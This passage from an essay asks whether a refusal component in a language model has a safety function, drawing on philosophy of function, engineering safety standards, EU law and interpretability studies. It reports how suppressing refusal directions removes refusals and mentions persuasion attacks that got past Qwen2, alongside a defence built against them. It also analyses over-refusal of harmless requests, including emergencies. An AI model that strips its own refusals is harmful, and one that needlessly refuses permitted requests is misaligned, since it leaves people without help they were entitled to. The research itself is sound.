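Refusal directions can also last after training has produced them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified several at different stages of a special training method and looked for them again at the end. In each of three models, seven or eight directions were still clearly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Four to six directions per model could each make the finished model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests, though only two or three could make it refuse over 90%. These results show that the directions lasted, but not why. Later training may have maintained them because of their effect, or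 it may have just left them unchanged, as happened to the second weight when its input was always 0.

### New, reinforced or co-opted

Given these findings, we need to distinguish between several histories that K might have had. In the table, "refusal examples" includes both demonstrations of refusals and rewards for them.

| History | What K did in the base model | What fine-tuning did | Is triggering refusals now K's function? |
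|---|---|---|---|
| New | Nothing consistent | Refusal examples built K's effect | Yes, if training went on to maintain it |
| Reinforced | Made refusals more likely where the text called for them | Refusal examples made the effect stronger or extended it to more requests | Yes, and a narrower version of it was K's function before |
| Co-opted | Something else, such as helping characters in stories turn down proposals | Refusal examples gave K new inputs, or gave its output a new use | Yes, perhaps in addition to the old function |
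| By-product | Anything | Other examples changed K, for instance to make replies politer, and refusals changed as a result | No |

The answers in the last column assume that training can be a form of selection. A theorist who thinks selection requires copying or actual rivals would answer "no" in every row, unless developers had chosen between checkpoints because of K.

Unlike biologists, who can't examine the first feathers, researchers with a network's training checkpoints can find K in each one, because the weights keep their positions throughout training. They can then measure its effect on refusals and on other tasks. If K is new, its counterpart in the base model should have little effect on anything. If K was co-opted, the counterpart should affect some other task before it affects refusals. These measurements also help in applying Schwartz's rule, which requires selection at some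 time and usefulness now. The earlier checkpoints provide evidence about selection, and the latest one provides evidence about current usefulness.

Timing alone can't distinguish a co-opted component from a by-product, because in both cases K begins to affect refusals during fine-tuning. To tell them apart, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of the same base checkpoint, leaving the refusal examples out of one. If K comes to trigger refusals in both, the refusal examples weren't needed to give it that effect.

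She could also record which training examples changed K. At each step the gradient is an average over the examples in the batch, so the total change in K's weights can be divided into a part due to refusal examples and a part due to everything else. This division is exact for plain gradient descent but only approximate for the more elaborate versions most developers use. If a large share of the change came from refusal examples, and K's effect on refusals grew as a result, that would be the most direct evidence that training changed K for that effect.

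By these standards, the refusal direction in OLMo-3 looks mostly new, and the ones in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 look reinforced, possibly through ChatGPT's own refusals. The one in LLaMA 1 could be either. These judgments apply only to directions, which can be new even if the heads and neurons that write to them are old, so K might be a co-opted neuron that contributes to a newly built direction. Settling that would require tracking K across checkpoints, which outsiders can do only for models whose developers release them.

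## Functions given by designers, and what engineering and law call a safety function

A fire door gets its function more directly, from the architect who put it there to hold back fire. That would be its function even if it were the first fire door ever made. Developers likewise want their models to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps that gives K a function whether or not training counts as selection.

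On the simplest account of this kind, a thing's function is whatever its maker or user intends it to do. According to *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy*, Neander takes roughly this view of tools and machines, but explains the functions of organs by natural selection. The account can assign functions to new inventions and to things that don't work, such as Millikan's example of a useless can opener. But it assigns too many functions. Someone may hang a crystal beside a computer, sincerely intending it to absorb radiation, but that intention doesn't make absorbing radiation the crystal's function.

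The philosophers Houkes and Vermaas, in *Theories of Technical Functions*, see most theories in this area as mixtures of three basic accounts, which rely on intentions, causal roles and evolution. Each has drawbacks by itself, so their own theory, called ICE after the three initials, uses all of them. It starts from a *use plan*, a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with the help of an object. Roughly, a person may say that an object has the function F, relative to a use plan, if:

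- she believes that the object can do F when people follow the plan, and that this helps the plan succeed (intention),
- she can justify those beliefs, for example from physics or from tests (causal role), and
- the people who developed the plan chose the object because it can do F, and passed the plan on to users (the evolutionary part).

The crystal fails the second condition. A fire extinguisher that has lost its pressure without anyone noticing meets all three, because its owner has good reason to think it works. The extinguisher therefore has a function, and it malfunctions when it produces no foam.

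### Does wanting a harmless model give K a function?

Refusing harmful requests could well be a design function of a whole model. Its developers chose the training for that purpose, tested the result and told customers what to expect. But before anyone finds K, nobody has any beliefs about it or has chosen it for any purpose.

If the developers intended only that some part of the network do the work, they didn't give that function to K in particular, even if K turned out to be the part that does it. Similarly, a manager who says that somebody should lock up at night hasn't given the job to any particular employee, even if the same person always does it. People also took willow bark for pain long before chemists isolated salicin, the ingredient mainly responsible. The bark was for relieving pain, but nobody had chosen the salicin for that purpose.

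ICE theory allows for such cases. *Engineering, science and biology* distinguishes functions that depend on a use plan from "functional roles", which an analyst can work out from an object's physical and chemical make-up without any plan. Salicin had such a role in the bark, and K has one in the model. A functional role is close to what Cummins means by a function, and having one does not give K a design function.

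Engineers assign functions to the parts of a machine by looking at its structure, and *The physical connection* (2006) argues that ICE theory can accommodate this practice for components. But an engineer who takes a pump apart can assume that another engineer chose each part for a reason, and nobody can assume that about K.

The developers did choose the training. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, lists "refusal training" among possible safeguards against sexual images made without consent, alongside filters and content classifiers. A training procedure can thus have a safety purpose even if nobody has given one to any of the components it produces.

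K can acquire a design function when someone puts it to use, just as the fallen masonry in Cummins's example became a sundial when local people began telling the time by it. Suppose a developer discovers that K is active on dangerous requests, tests how reliably this happens, and instructs her staff to review any conversation in which K's activation is high. K then has the design function of flagging conversations, not triggering refusals, even though nobody designed K itself. It has this function from the day she adopts the plan. A researcher who only publishes a paper calling K a safety neuron does not give it a design function.

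There is much less room for dispute about the function of a part that someone installs deliberately. A developer might train a probe to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations, and add a rule that stops the reply when the probe's score is high. Gradient descent set the probe's weights, just as it set K's, and no single weight in the probe has an assigned job either. But the developer decided what the probe as a whole should do, tested it against that standard and connected it to the rule. If the probe misses a harmful request, it has malfunctioned by her standard, but no designer's standard applies when K misses one.

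A separate classifier, a second model that reads requests or replies, is even easier to treat as a component with its own function, because a developer can test it alone and replace it without changing the main model. A probe, however, depends on the main model's activations, so fine-tuning that model may stop the probe from working.

### Safety functions in engineering

Engineers who build protective equipment expect more from a designer than the intention to make it safe. Their main general standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic safety systems, including software. The IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A fire door that is always shut contributes to safety, but it would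 have to swing shut when an alarm sounds to contribute to functional safety as well.

A *safety function* in this sense has to be specified in advance. A hazard analysis identifies a dangerous event and what the equipment must do to prevent it or limit its consequences. A risk assessment then determines how reliably the equipment must do this. A related standard for motor drives, which Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* reproduces, adds that the function must aim to "achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. In an overheating chemical plant, that could mean opening a valve to relieve the pressure.

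In an example from IEC, valve Y should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent pressure vessel X from rupturing, and it should reduce the risk by a factor of 150. If the valve is needed only occasionally, this means it may fail about once in every 150 times it is needed. The standard groups these factors into four *safety integrity levels*. Level 1 covers factors of 10 to 100, and each later level covers a range ten times higher, so valve Y's function is at level 2.

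The level applies to the whole function rather than to the valve alone. A sensor must measure the pressure, a controller must detect that it is too high, and the valve must open. Even a very reliable valve is no help if the sensor is stuck. Similarly, K would at most carry out one step of a safety function, because it depends on the components before and after it.

The similar factor for K is 16, since the model answered 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests with K suppressed and 50 with K working. That looks like level 1, but nobody has named a hazard. The 1,000 requests might include insults as well as poisons, and one dangerous answer may matter more than forty rude ones. The requests in a test may also differ from those the model will receive. IEC explains that engineers introduced the levels largely because of *systematic* failures, such as errors in specifications or software, rather than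 random wear. K's failures are systematic. The model may answer the same 50 requests every time, and people can search for those requests, whereas nobody chooses the pressure in a boiler to make its valve stick.

IEC also cites a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems went wrong. Faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, more than were traced to any other stage of the equipment's life. Engineers can't check for this kind of error in a component that nobody specified.

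Some things make a system safer without having a safety function. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, puts inherently safe design first and treats protective functions as only one way of dealing with hazards. A factory that stores no poisonous gas doesn't need an alarm to detect it. Likewise, a model that never learned a dangerous recipe is safer, though no component makes it so.

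### Two ways to be a safety component in European law

The AI Act uses the term "safety component" to help decide which AI systems are high-risk and must meet stricter rules. The 2026 amendment changed the definition, in Article 3(14), and the new wording has been in force since 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. A component of a product or an AI system now qualifies in either of two ways:

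- it "fulfils a safety function" for the product or system, which it does if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property, or
- its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The amendment added the explanation of a safety function. According to its preamble, companies could not clearly tell which systems the earlier definition covered, and the definition risked classing too many as high-risk. Also according to the preamble, the provider, the company that supplies the system, determines the system's intended purpose. A system does not qualify just because it is built into a regulated product.

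This first part of the definition closely resembles the intention account. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Those instructions play much the same role as Houkes and Vermaas's use plan. Unlike ICE theory, though, the Act's definition doesn't require anyone to have good reason to believe that the component works. That makes sense in a law, because regulators also need authority over components that don't work, such as defective smoke detectors.

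The second limb is closer to Cummins because it concerns what depends on a component, whether or not anyone intended the component for safety. A brake pipe whose maker describes it only as a pipe for carrying fluid may not meet the first limb, but people could die if it bursts. The same could be true of the components that feed K. Suppose component J responds to the names of chemicals, and the model uses it both for homework questions and as an input to K. Nobody intended J to prevent anything, but if J stopped working, K might miss a request for a poison.

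The resemblance to Cummins is only partial, because "failure" implies a standard that the component has fallen short of. For the brake pipe, the standard comes from its design, since a leaking pipe is not doing what its maker intended. J has no such design, so if fine-tuning leads it to ignore a certain chemical, someone has to decide whether it has failed or merely changed. On an etiological account, J's training may settle the question. Otherwise, we can say only that the change was dangerous.

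A component can also meet the first limb without the second. A spare smoke alarm has a safety function, but its failure endangers no one while another alarm in the room still works. The Act is about AI systems and equipment, not neurons, but the same distinction applies to parts of networks.

| Part | Did anyone intend it to reduce a risk? | Would its failure endanger people? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier installed to block recipes for poison | Yes | Yes, if nothing else would block them |
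| Spare smoke alarm | Yes | Not while the other alarm works |
| Brake pipe, described as carrying fluid | No | Yes |
| J, which supplies K | No | Possibly |
| K, before anyone finds it | No | Possibly |

The amendment narrows the first part of the definition but leaves the second in place. New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the date these paragraphs begin to apply. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more strictly, as one that must both serve an intended safety function and endanger people if it fails. This would exclude a part like the brake pipe.

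### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to look for safety in components. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on accidents in complex systems, Nancy Leveson (2012) writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." One of her examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 and killed 193 people. Its car deck had no dividers, so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, and water that got in ran to one side. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable made decisions that were reasonable given what each of them knew, but none of them could see how their decisions would combine.

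*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point about a valve. An engineer can inspect a valve to learn whether it is reliable, but not whether the plant is safe, and a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. The paper also describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The piece's design function was to prevent accidents, but it caused one, so even a well-documented safety function does not guarantee that a part makes the system safer.

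Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply a similar argument to language models, mainly to their misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may look like any other urgent message from work. The harm is in the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model. To ensure that a model never writes a phishing email, developers would have to stop it from writing any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming mail. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also see some use in training models to refuse requests.

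The argument is strong when a model is given only one innocent-looking piece of a task, but weaker for the agents that companies now sell, which may carry out a whole task themselves. An agent asked to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords has most of the context that the chatbot lacked. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several agents, so missing context remains a problem, but how serious it is depends on how people use the model.

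A component can still have a specified role in keeping a system safe. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere. That is true, but it doesn't make safety a property of the model. A mechanic can make a journey safer by repairing the brakes, but its safety also depends on the driver and the road. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, explain that controlling a property of a whole system requires controlling its individual components as well as their interactions.

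The handbook's method starts with the losses that people want to avoid, then identifies the system states that could lead to them. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearest city. They call a release a hazard because it would cause a loss in the worst conditions, even if the wind would carry it out to sea on a particular day. Similarly, the developers of an assistant can't control what a user does with a recipe for poison, but they can treat giving out the recipe as a hazard. They can then make a component responsible for preventing it, without having to show that each refusal prevented harm.

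Leveson and Thomas warn against using "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the description is supposed to define what unsafe means. The term "safety neuron" has the same fault, since it doesn't define what safe means. A proper specification for a classifier might be: "When the assistant drafts a reply containing working instructions for any poison on this list, the classifier stops it before the user sees it, and misses no more than one such draft in 1,000." This specification includes a hazard, a safe state and a required reliability, and a tester can check whether the classifier meets it.

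A developer could write a specification for K too, but she would have to check K again each time she fine-tuned the model. In the British study, changes made after the equipment entered service were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents. Fine-tuning is such a change. Unless the developer takes steps to preserve K's effect, fine-tuning may remove it while improving the model's scores on everything she measures.

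## Refusing, recognising harm and preventing harm

Before writing a specification for K, a developer has to decide whether K's function is to make the model refuse harmful requests, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or to prevent harm to people. Reports of "safety" components often conflate these functions, although a model can do any one of them without the other two.

- A model *refuses* a request when its reply declines to supply what the user asked for.
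- It *recognises harm* when its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a way that it can use, for instance to label them correctly.
- It *prevents harm* when somebody comes to less harm than they would have if the model had supplied what the user asked for.

Refusing and recognising harm are facts about the model. Preventing harm also depends on what people would have done with the answer.

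| Case | Does the model refuse? | Does it recognise harm? | Does its reply prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks how to kill a process, and the model declines because of the word "kill" | Yes | No | No |
| Someone planning a theft asks how car thieves work, and the model gives a general outline without usable detail | No | Yes | Yes, if the details would have helped |
| A parent whose child has swallowed bleach asks what to do, and the model says it can't discuss poisons | Yes | No, because the request is harmless | No, it adds to the danger |
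| A user asks for a letter threatening a witness, and the model can label the request as harmful but writes the letter | No | Yes | No |
| The model tries to give a recipe for a poison, without registering any danger, and the recipe doesn't work | No | No | Yes |

In the programmer example, the model refuses but neither recognises nor prevents harm. In the letter example it only recognises harm, and in the useless recipe example it only prevents harm.

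### What K contributes to refusal and to safety

In the invented test, suppressing K removed 750 refusals of harmful requests and 25 of harmless ones. Assume the model refuses each of these requests when K is working and answers it when K is suppressed. Of the 750 answers to harmful requests, 300 would have given usable help to someone who meant harm, and the other 450 were wrong, vague or no better than a web search. Of the 25 harmless requests, 5 came from people in an emergency.

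K accounts for 775 of the 980 refusals in the test, or 79%. Its contribution to safety is harder to state, because those refusals kept 300 usable answers from people who may have meant harm and 5 answers from people who urgently needed them.

Withholding an answer doesn't always prevent a harm, so it would be a mistake to subtract 5 from 300. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the 300 usable answers would have led to a serious injury, and that 1 of the 5 people in an emergency was seriously injured because they got no answer. K would then have prevented three serious injuries and contributed to one.

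The balance also depends on who uses the model. The test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but in ordinary use perhaps one request in 1,000 is harmful, which would mean 999,000 harmless requests for every 1,000 harmful ones. At the rates in the test, K would still prevent 300 usable answers to harmful requests, but it would also make the model refuse about 25,000 harmless ones, some 5,000 of them from people in emergencies. On the same assumptions about injuries, K would prevent three injuries and contribute to about a thousand. The number it contributes to would probably be far lower in practice, since testers tend to choose harmless requests that sound alarming. Still, the same component could make one group of users safer and another less safe, with no change in the network.

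Another component might be needed for only 310 refusals of harmful requests, including the same 300, and for none of the needless refusals. It would contribute less than half as much as K to refusal but more to safety. Researchers who rank components by their effect on the refusal rate would put K first.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Researchers have often also used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two separately. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last formatting token, just before the reply begins. The model has the whole instruction available at both positions.

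The researchers first located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Comparing these clusters can't separate harm from refusal, because the model refused every harmful instruction in them and accepted every harmless one. So they looked at where the activations fell when the model made a mistake, by accepting a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one.

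At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model mistakenly accepted lay nearer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused lay nearer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the formatting tokens, each mistake instead lay nearer to the cluster that matched the model's reply.

The same method would help with K. In the invented test, the model correctly refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one in 1,920 of the 2,000 cases. The informative cases are the 50 harmful requests that it answers and the 30 harmless ones that it refuses. K tracks harm if it is active on the 50 and inactive on the 30, and refusal if the pattern is reversed.

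Zhao and colleagues also derived a *harmfulness direction*, the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals alone would not have shown that the two directions do different things.

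To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" test. They described what a user wanted, such as to make a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if not. This reversed the usual use of the two words, since "Certainly" usually begins a helpful reply and "No" suits a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", which is the wrong answer.

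Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction directly brings out refusal words. The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged, because a push towards "No" would produce that answer whatever the judgment was. Asking the model to answer "A" or "B" would remove this ambiguity.

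Replying to a reader's question, the researchers said that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description. Adding the direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal, which vary with the context. They left open whether language models have any general concept of declining to answer. In Cummins's terms, the experiments support the claim that the direction has a causal-role function relative to the capacity to produce refusing words, a narrower capacity than declining dangerous requests.

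The separation matters for safeguards. Zhao and colleagues report that some attacks, and some further training, reduce refusals but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so they built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by where its activations lie relative to the harmful and harmless clusters. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

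Those requests were all harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. But Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, which makes the comparison more meaningful. Latent Guard has a design function, like a probe that a developer installs, although the harmfulness direction existed in the model before anyone used it as a guard.

Another response is to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions through fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) describes a method for doing this and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. If the method works as intended, a refusal is better evidence that the model has recognised harm, but not that refusing makes anyone safer.

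### Refusals that have nothing to do with safety

Models also decline requests because they can't carry them out or don't understand them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Six concerned safety, content policy or professional advice. Four concerned requests that exceeded the model's abilities, treated it as a person, left out necessary information or had no definite answer. The last was needless refusal of harmless requests.

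Each kind of refusal had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one group, and refusals based on ability or missing information formed another. But adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The refusals differed mainly in their wording. Some directions made the model stress that it wasn't human, and others made it say that it was confused or that the request was illegal.

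Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model got half of each set right. Strengthening any one direction in Gemma made it refuse more than nine in ten requests in each set. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, because it gained roughly as many wrong refusals as right ones, so steering did not make it better at deciding what to refuse.

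They explain the pattern by dividing the directions into learned features. A small core of features is active in many kinds of refusal, while many others are active in only one or a few. Weakening the direction for safety refusals also left many other kinds of refusal in place, so the shared mechanism isn't the only one.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal more closely, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. The prompts in one set might all ask how to find somebody's phone number. One would name an invented person, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Another would name a real person whose number is private, so the model should refuse in order to protect that person. Each of these two prompts had a near-copy that the model could properly answer.

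For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones. The resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. These values are higher than most of those for Gemma in the other study, perhaps partly because the prompts shared topics and wording.

But the overlap was uneven. A classifier trained to separate refused from answerable prompts in the safety pairs was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs. One trained on the knowledge pairs was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The directions diverged most in the last layers. In those layers, the part they shared was associated with words such as "sorry", and the part that distinguished them separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son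 and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify", because the refusal seems to be determined before the grounds for it.

They kept only sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended, so the pattern may be less clear for borderline requests. If it holds, though, K could belong to the shared stage and have no particular connection with danger. A researcher could check by asking the model for the phone number of an invented person. If suppressing K makes the model supply a number, K helps the model decline requests for information it lacks as well as information it shouldn't reveal. It would then be misleading to call K a "safety component" rather than a "refusal component".

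A refusal signal may also fail to produce a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) report that whether two models expressed refusal depended on late-layer representations of the persona each model had adopted.

### The geometry of needless refusals

Needless refusals could come from the ordinary refusal mechanism responding to the wrong requests, or partly from mechanisms of their own. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a difference between needless and ordinary refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?". One of their examples asks the model to decrypt a message that turns out to read "whole but though red wine".

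Refusals of harmful instructions lay along nearly the same direction whatever the task, but the direction from answering to needlessly refusing differed by task, because a needless refusal to translate lay close to successful translations and a needless refusal to decrypt lay close to successful decryptions. At layer 17, the average direction for needless refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful instructions.

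This result could hold in the same model as Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless instructions resemble other refusals just before the reply, though the two seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues tested only which of two clusters each instruction was closer to. Maskey and colleagues compared refusals across very different tasks, and the task affected the activations more than the refusal did.

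Weakening the general refusal direction reduced proper refusals more than needless ones, while corrections made separately for each task did better. Suppressing K, by contrast, removes similar shares of both kinds of refusal. If needless refusals also depend on components that matter little for harmful requests, a developer could adjust those components and leave K alone. The evidence for this comes mostly from one model, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

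### Rewarding safe replies instead of refusals

OpenAI has changed its training in a way that separates safety from refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training makes a model focus on the user's apparent intent. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. One of these responses was a mistake, and which one depends on whether the details were dangerous.

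*Safe-completion* training judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving only general guidance, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, scoring models then give each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general outline with safer alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The formula assigns no value to refusing itself, but a refusal can earn a good reward if it includes an explanation and points the user somewhere useful.

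OpenAI also changed what counts as unsafe in requests about wrongdoing. It used to consider whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for the wrongdoing, and now considers whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The new test is closer to preventing harm, since it depends partly on what the user could have done without the reply.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the extra failures were probably less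 serious.

GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, also did better than o3. It was 9 percentage points safer on requests with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Of its unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These models differed in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training. In that comparison, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

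All of these people and scoring models judged only text, so nobody measured how much harm the replies prevented. But the results are strong evidence against using the refusal rate as a measure of safety. If such a model avoids danger by leaving out a quantity or a procedure, a search for components that affect refusals may miss the safety components responsible.

### What refusal training selects for

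Refusal training could have strengthened K because K produced refusal phrases, because it made the model decline requests that raters call harmful, or because it prevented harm. These effects often occur together, just as hearts are red and also pump blood. The distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* comes from Elliott Sober, who illustrated it with a child's toy.

The toy is a cylinder with layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so shaking it sorts balls by size. If all the small balls are red, only small red balls reach the bottom. This is selection of red balls, but selection for smallness. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains how to tell which property made the difference. Here it was size, because a large red ball would not have reached the bottom and a small blue one would have.

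The same kind of test applies to K.

| What K might do | A case in which this comes apart from the other effects | Would training strengthen K for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce declining phrases | The reply apologises and then gives the recipe | Yes, if the model learns from demonstrations that begin with an apology; probably not, if raters score whole replies |
| Decline what raters call harmful | The model declines a harmless request that raters mistake for a harmful one | Yes |
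| Prevent harm | The model declines a dangerous request that raters think is harmless | No |

Training on demonstrations raises the probability of every token in the example, including the opening words. A component that only adds "I'm sorry" after the word "kill" therefore lowers the loss, even if it does nothing to identify danger. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found evidence that training encourages such shortcuts. They fine-tuned several base models on the same harmful requests, using replies that contained either a standard refusal and a reason or only the reason.

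With both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in one test, and declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. With only the reasons, it answered 71%. It complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests in both cases, but its compliance on another set rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with only the reasons.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the standard refusal only to replies about requests containing a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, such as questions about photography, instead of 88%. But the refusal wording wasn't the only cause. When every safety reply began with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless requests in the first test. Any fixed opening seems to encourage the model to link particular words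 with a particular response.

What K was selected for may depend on how developers taught the model to refuse. If they used formulaic demonstrations, the most accurate description could be "producing a standard opening after alarming words". If they used raters who read whole replies, "declining what raters call harmful" is a better description. In either case, K wasn't selected for preventing harm.

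### The frog, the fly and the pellet

That conclusion may be premature, because a part can be selected for several effects in a chain. Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In the frog's natural surroundings such things are often flies, but it will also snap at a pellet. Is its detector for finding flies, or for finding small, dark, moving things?

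The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Sober's distinction doesn't settle the matter, because neither effect was a mere accompaniment. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. Neander gives the example of a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. This increased the animal's oxygen uptake, which let it reach richer pasture on higher ground, so it was healthier and more likely to survive. Selection favoured the gene for this whole chain of effects.

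One could describe a similar chain for K, from an apology to a refusal, a withheld recipe and a poisoning that doesn't happen. But the two chains differ at the end. Earlier frogs ate flies, and this helped determine which frogs survived. Refusal training ordinarily responds only to the loss or score that a text receives, so the chain that strengthened K ends with that loss or score.

In Neander's view, the frog's visual system can't have been selected for responding to nutrition, because it isn't sensitive to nutrition. Its signal means something like "small, dark and moving". By the same reasoning, if K responds only to alarming words, training can't have selected it for responding to danger, however often alarming words and danger occurred together.

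Some philosophers still say that the detector is for flies. They argue that frogs wouldn't have evolved it if small, dark things had not been flies, and would have evolved a detector of red triangles if flies had looked like that. The equivalent argument about refusal has some historical support. Developers probably wouldn't have taught models to refuse if they had thought that refusing didn't improve safety, and OpenAI rewarded a different kind of reply when it judged it safer.

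Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning proves too much. If flies had not improved frogs' chances of reproducing, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did, so by the same reasoning the detector would be for finding "fitness-enhancing things". The argument about refusal has the same weakness. A company might not have taught its models to refuse if refusing didn't protect its reputation, but it would be odd to conclude that K's function is to protect that reputation.

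Goode and Griffiths think the frog's detector has several correct descriptions, each suited to a different science, and that this is harmless. Artiga disagrees. He argues that "red" and "coloured" are two levels of description of one thing because a red ball must be coloured. But something can be small, dark and moving without being a fly, so the two are different properties. He also thinks that those who use Sober's test to show that the detector is for flies conclude more than the test supports.

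Artiga's point against Goode and Griffiths also applies to K. Apologising, declining and preventing harm can each occur without the others, so they aren't just three descriptions of one achievement. A claim that K's function is one of them rather than another could therefore be false.

### Refusal as a means to safety

There is still a good case for calling refusal a safety function. Developers reward refusals as a means of keeping dangerous help from people who would misuse it, not the other way round. Neander uses the same kind of asymmetry to explain why vision is about objects rather than the light that comes from them. Animals evolved to respond to the light because that was a way of responding to the objects.

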